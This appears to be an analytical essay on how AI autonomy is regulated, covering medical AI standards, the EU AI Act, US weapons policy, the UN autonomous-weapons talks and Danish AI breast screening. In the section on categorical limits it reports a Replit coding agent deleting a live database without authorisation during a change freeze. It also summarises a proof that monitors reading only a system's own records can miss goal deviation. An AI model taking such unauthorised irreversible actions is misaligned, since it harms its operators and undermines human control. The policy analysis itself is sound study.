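An organisation that wants to deploy an AI system is usually the first to interpret an open standard, and it can interpret it generously. Suppose a system makes errors in 7% of cases, while a hospital's daytime specialists make errors in 5% and the junior doctors who cover the nights make errors in 9%. If the hospital wanted to use the system around the clock, it could report only the comparison with the junior doctors.

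Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, compare an AI system with the best clinician reasonably available to make the decision. This standard excludes a star specialist who could not see every patient, and it doesn't let the AI qualify by beating a poor clinician when a better one is available. In the example, the system could replace the junior doctors at night but not the specialists by day. A regulator could publish this definition, make hospitals name their comparator before testing and have independent assessors check the choice. That would stop the most obvious abuse, but a hospital could still weaken the comparator by no longer paying a specialist to be on call.

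Mainz and colleagues also argue that hospitals can sometimes justify using an AI system that is less accurate than people, because it is cheaper or gives an answer sooner. Time matters in diseases where early treatment saves lives, and money saved on diagnosis can pay for other care. They accept that this argument has limits. A hospital that used a less accurate test for stomach cancer to pay for better treatment of broken ankles might increase total welfare, but many people would think it wrong to risk a few patients' lives for small benefits to many others. The argument is reasonable, but it gives deployers another figure to exaggerate. A regulator could require the hospital to prove what the savings paid for, though even an honest hospital may find that hard because the money goes into its general budget.

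Another objection is that an open standard treats similar cases differently. Two hospitals with the same software and equally good staff could get opposite decisions because different assessors handled their applications. A regulator can measure this by sending the same anonymised file to ten assessors who don't confer. If seven approve it and three refuse, the result depends heavily on who assesses the file. Publishing decisions with reasons should gradually bring assessors closer together, much as court judgments clarify what an open standard requires.

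Rules have the opposite fault and can treat unlike cases alike. A single limit on errors, for example, would count a missed heart attack the same as a needless blood test. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* argues that the EU's categories are too coarse, so software that checks machinery for superficial scratches may face a regulatory burden out of proportion to the harm it could do. Better criteria can reduce both kinds of unfairness, but some borderline cases will remain under either approach.

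Discretion can also blur responsibility. After a patient is harmed, the developer can say that the hospital judged the setting suitable, the hospital can say that an assessor agreed, and the assessor can say that the hospital supplied the evidence. Putting the burden of proof on the deployer helps, especially if a named official has to sign the application. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument. So an institution can be answerable for its AI without a detailed rule. Responsibility is harder to assign when the hospital and the assessor were both careful and a rare error still injured someone. A fund could compensate the patient, but it would not be clear that anyone had done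 anything wrong.

The most serious objection to judgement by context may be that pressure moves each decision towards more autonomy. Reviewers' salaries appear in the budget every month, while the harm they prevent may be rare and hard to see. A developer can also keep applying after a refusal. If each assessment has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system, and a developer gets five independent assessments, the chance of at least one approval is 41%. Regulators can limit this by making applicants disclose every earlier refusal and by accepting a new application only if the system or the setting has changed.

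Expiry dates also counter this pressure. They work best with published pass marks, which the Utah agreement lacks. Once a hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, letting the AI's permission expire would mean closing the service, and few officials will want to do that over a moderate rise in errors. Independent assessors might be firmer, but if there are few of them and deployers pay their fees, they also have a reason to approve the system.

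### Three texts on human control

Lawmakers and diplomats have often chosen wording that depends on context. The table compares an EU law, an American defence policy and a draft from international talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

| Text | Wording on human control | Who first decides what it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context of use | Developers and deployers | Binding law, but not yet in application |
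| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Defence officials and commanders | Department policy |
| Draft from the UN weapons talks | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Each state | None |

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A system may act without a person approving each action if people can understand its limits, monitor it, override it and stop it. The article sets a firmer rule for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The organisation using it generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Kaplow's analysis suggests it is sensible to use an open standard for a wide range of systems and a firm rule for one narrow use, because it would take a great deal of work to decide in advance how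 much oversight every kind of high-risk system needs.

The Act left details to be worked out later, which has contributed to a delay. Most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

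The 2023 version of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable, because a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act and may have no civilians nearby, while a drone that looks for fighters in a town may have more time and far more civilians to avoid harming.

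The directive relies on procedure to fill the gap. Unless a weapon falls into an exempt category, senior officials must review it before development and again before the armed forces field it. But these officials work for the department that wants the weapon, so they are not independent. The department can also rewrite the directive.

### The weapons talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. An expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement. Its text of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), would have barred states from acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. It also contained the clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

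Much of the argument was about whether that clause would add anything to existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the group's chair moved it from a part of the text about existing obligations to a part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. A state that believes it already complies with existing law has nothing to change if the clause only restates that law, but it may have to redesign a weapon or stop using it if the clause creates a new duty.

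By September 2026 the wording had become "control and human judgment". According to UN transcripts, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because it made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control throughout a weapon's operation. Both countries could support the wording partly because it left open whether control must be constant and direct.

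EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the group adopted its report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The convention's review conference in Geneva in November had to make the decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the conference in detail from a treaty supporter's perspective. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft under discussion was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and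 restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss diplomat who presided called the result a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible. But the same rule will apply in 2028, so any state that opposed binding rules this year can block them again.

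These talks are a hard test for context-sensitive standards. A medical regulator can demand a hospital's data, send an assessor and withdraw permission, but a state at war holds the evidence about its own weapons, keeps much of it secret and is often the first judge of its own conduct. The state could publish criteria, but independent assessment and a burden of proof require somebody the state must answer to. Without that, the state using the weapon may decide for itself what is "context-appropriate".

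### The case for categorical limits

A categorical limit forbids something in every setting, regardless of the other criteria. It makes most sense where discretion is hardest to check and mistakes are hardest to undo. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. It would allow others within limits, such as on the type of target and the area and duration of use. It has also produced a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain (ICRC, 2026). After the November conference, the ICRC repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", JURIST reports.

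The Red Cross position combines bans with requirements that vary by context. The bans have a practical advantage, because outsiders can more easily find out whether a weapon is built to target people than whether a commander used appropriate judgement. This advantage is smaller for weapons that run on software, since an update might turn a weapon that attacks vehicles into one that attacks people. Many supporters of a ban also believe, on moral grounds, that no machine should decide to kill a person, even if it performs better than a human would.

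In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli argue for a categorical rule that nobody should build fully autonomous software agents. They rank agents by how much control people give up. The lowest rank is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people, especially to their safety, grow as people give up more control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

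Even if risk always rises with autonomy, the benefits may rise faster in some settings, such as a district where most patients never see a clinician. But Mitchell and colleagues' limit wouldn't rule out most of the medical systems that officials are considering, because software that examines retinas or renews prescriptions for listed drugs has a fixed task and doesn't write its own code. Their argument is stronger for open-ended agents. If nobody can list the situations an agent will face, nobody can test whether it is ready for them or say whom to compare it with, so a context-sensitive standard is hard to apply.

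It is hard to decide where full autonomy begins. Agents that write and run code are now ordinary tools. Li and colleagues cite Google's figure that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. That approval covers the code that goes into Google's products, but an agent may run plenty of other code while it works. Li and colleagues also mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without authorisation during a freeze on changes. A ban on running untested code outside an isolated computer, or on taking irreversible actions without a check, would be narrower than the ban Mitchell and colleagues want, and easier to enforce because an engineer could tell whether an agent had broken it.

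Li and colleagues defend a different kind of limit. They prove that a monitor that reads only a system's own records cannot always tell whether the system has kept to its goal, because a good run and a bad one can leave identical records. More monitors reading the same records don't help. For example, an invented reference in a scientific paper can look exactly like a real one, and only a search of the literature will expose it. This supports requiring some outside check in every setting where such errors matter. Software can search the literature too, so the proof doesn't show that a person must make the check. Li and colleagues accept automating routine checks but insist that people must authorise the system's purpose and any change to it.

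### Breast screening in Denmark

The most familiar fixed rule in medicine is that a clinician must always make the final decision. Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, find three commitments behind this rule in the research and policy literature. AI should respect the autonomy of patients and clinicians, clinicians should be able to monitor and challenge its outputs, and it should never have final authority. They argue that breast screening in Denmark is in tension with all three and that people there still regard it as acceptable.

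Denmark invites women aged 50 to 69 for breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, and neither sees the other's assessment. If they disagree, the case goes to a consensus conference for a third reading. In the Capital Region, AI gives each mammogram a risk score from 0 to 100 and replaces the first radiologist when the score is 42 or lower. The remaining radiologist does not see the AI's assessment and cannot overrule it alone; disagreements still go to the conference.

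Jensen and Bjerring give two reasons why this might be acceptable. Denmark is short of radiologists, and waiting to hear whether one has cancer is frightening, so a faster answer is a form of care. They doubt that the shortage is a sufficient explanation, because the whole Danish health system is under pressure but has not adopted similar AI everywhere. They contrast screening, which takes about five minutes and involves no conversation with a doctor, with the prevention of sudden cardiac death. In an interview study, patients at risk wanted a doctor to take responsibility for decisions such as whether to implant a device.

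The evidence that people accept the arrangement is indirect. Jensen and Bjerring infer acceptance from policy documents, press reports and hospitals' use of the system, and did not survey radiologists or the women they screen. Health authorities short of staff may adopt a system because they see no other way to keep the service running, which is the pressure towards autonomy that critics of discretion fear. A simpler explanation for why AI reached breast screening first is that mammograms are highly standardised and hospitals have large collections of them for training and testing software.

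The Danish system is also less autonomous than it seems from the dispute. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, so the AI cannot clear a woman by itself. It can only decide, without anyone's approval, that one radiologist is enough for her case. This is similar to the Swedish trial, in which AI replaced the second human reading for most women.

Jensen and Bjerring count hiding the AI's assessment from the radiologist as a loss of oversight, because the radiologist cannot question an assessment they never see. But hiding it also protects the radiologist from automation bias, which made inexperienced radiologists far less accurate in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If Denmark required radiologists to see and approve each AI assessment, it would follow more closely the principle that clinicians should oversee AI, but it might find fewer cancers.

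A better-designed limit would require a radiologist to read a woman's mammogram before she is cleared of breast cancer. The Danish system already meets this limit, which would preserve much of what people want when they ask for a clinician to have the last word. Denmark can work within it because the country has some radiologists, though too few. The same limit on tuberculosis screening would stop a mobile X-ray programme in a district where nobody can read the films.
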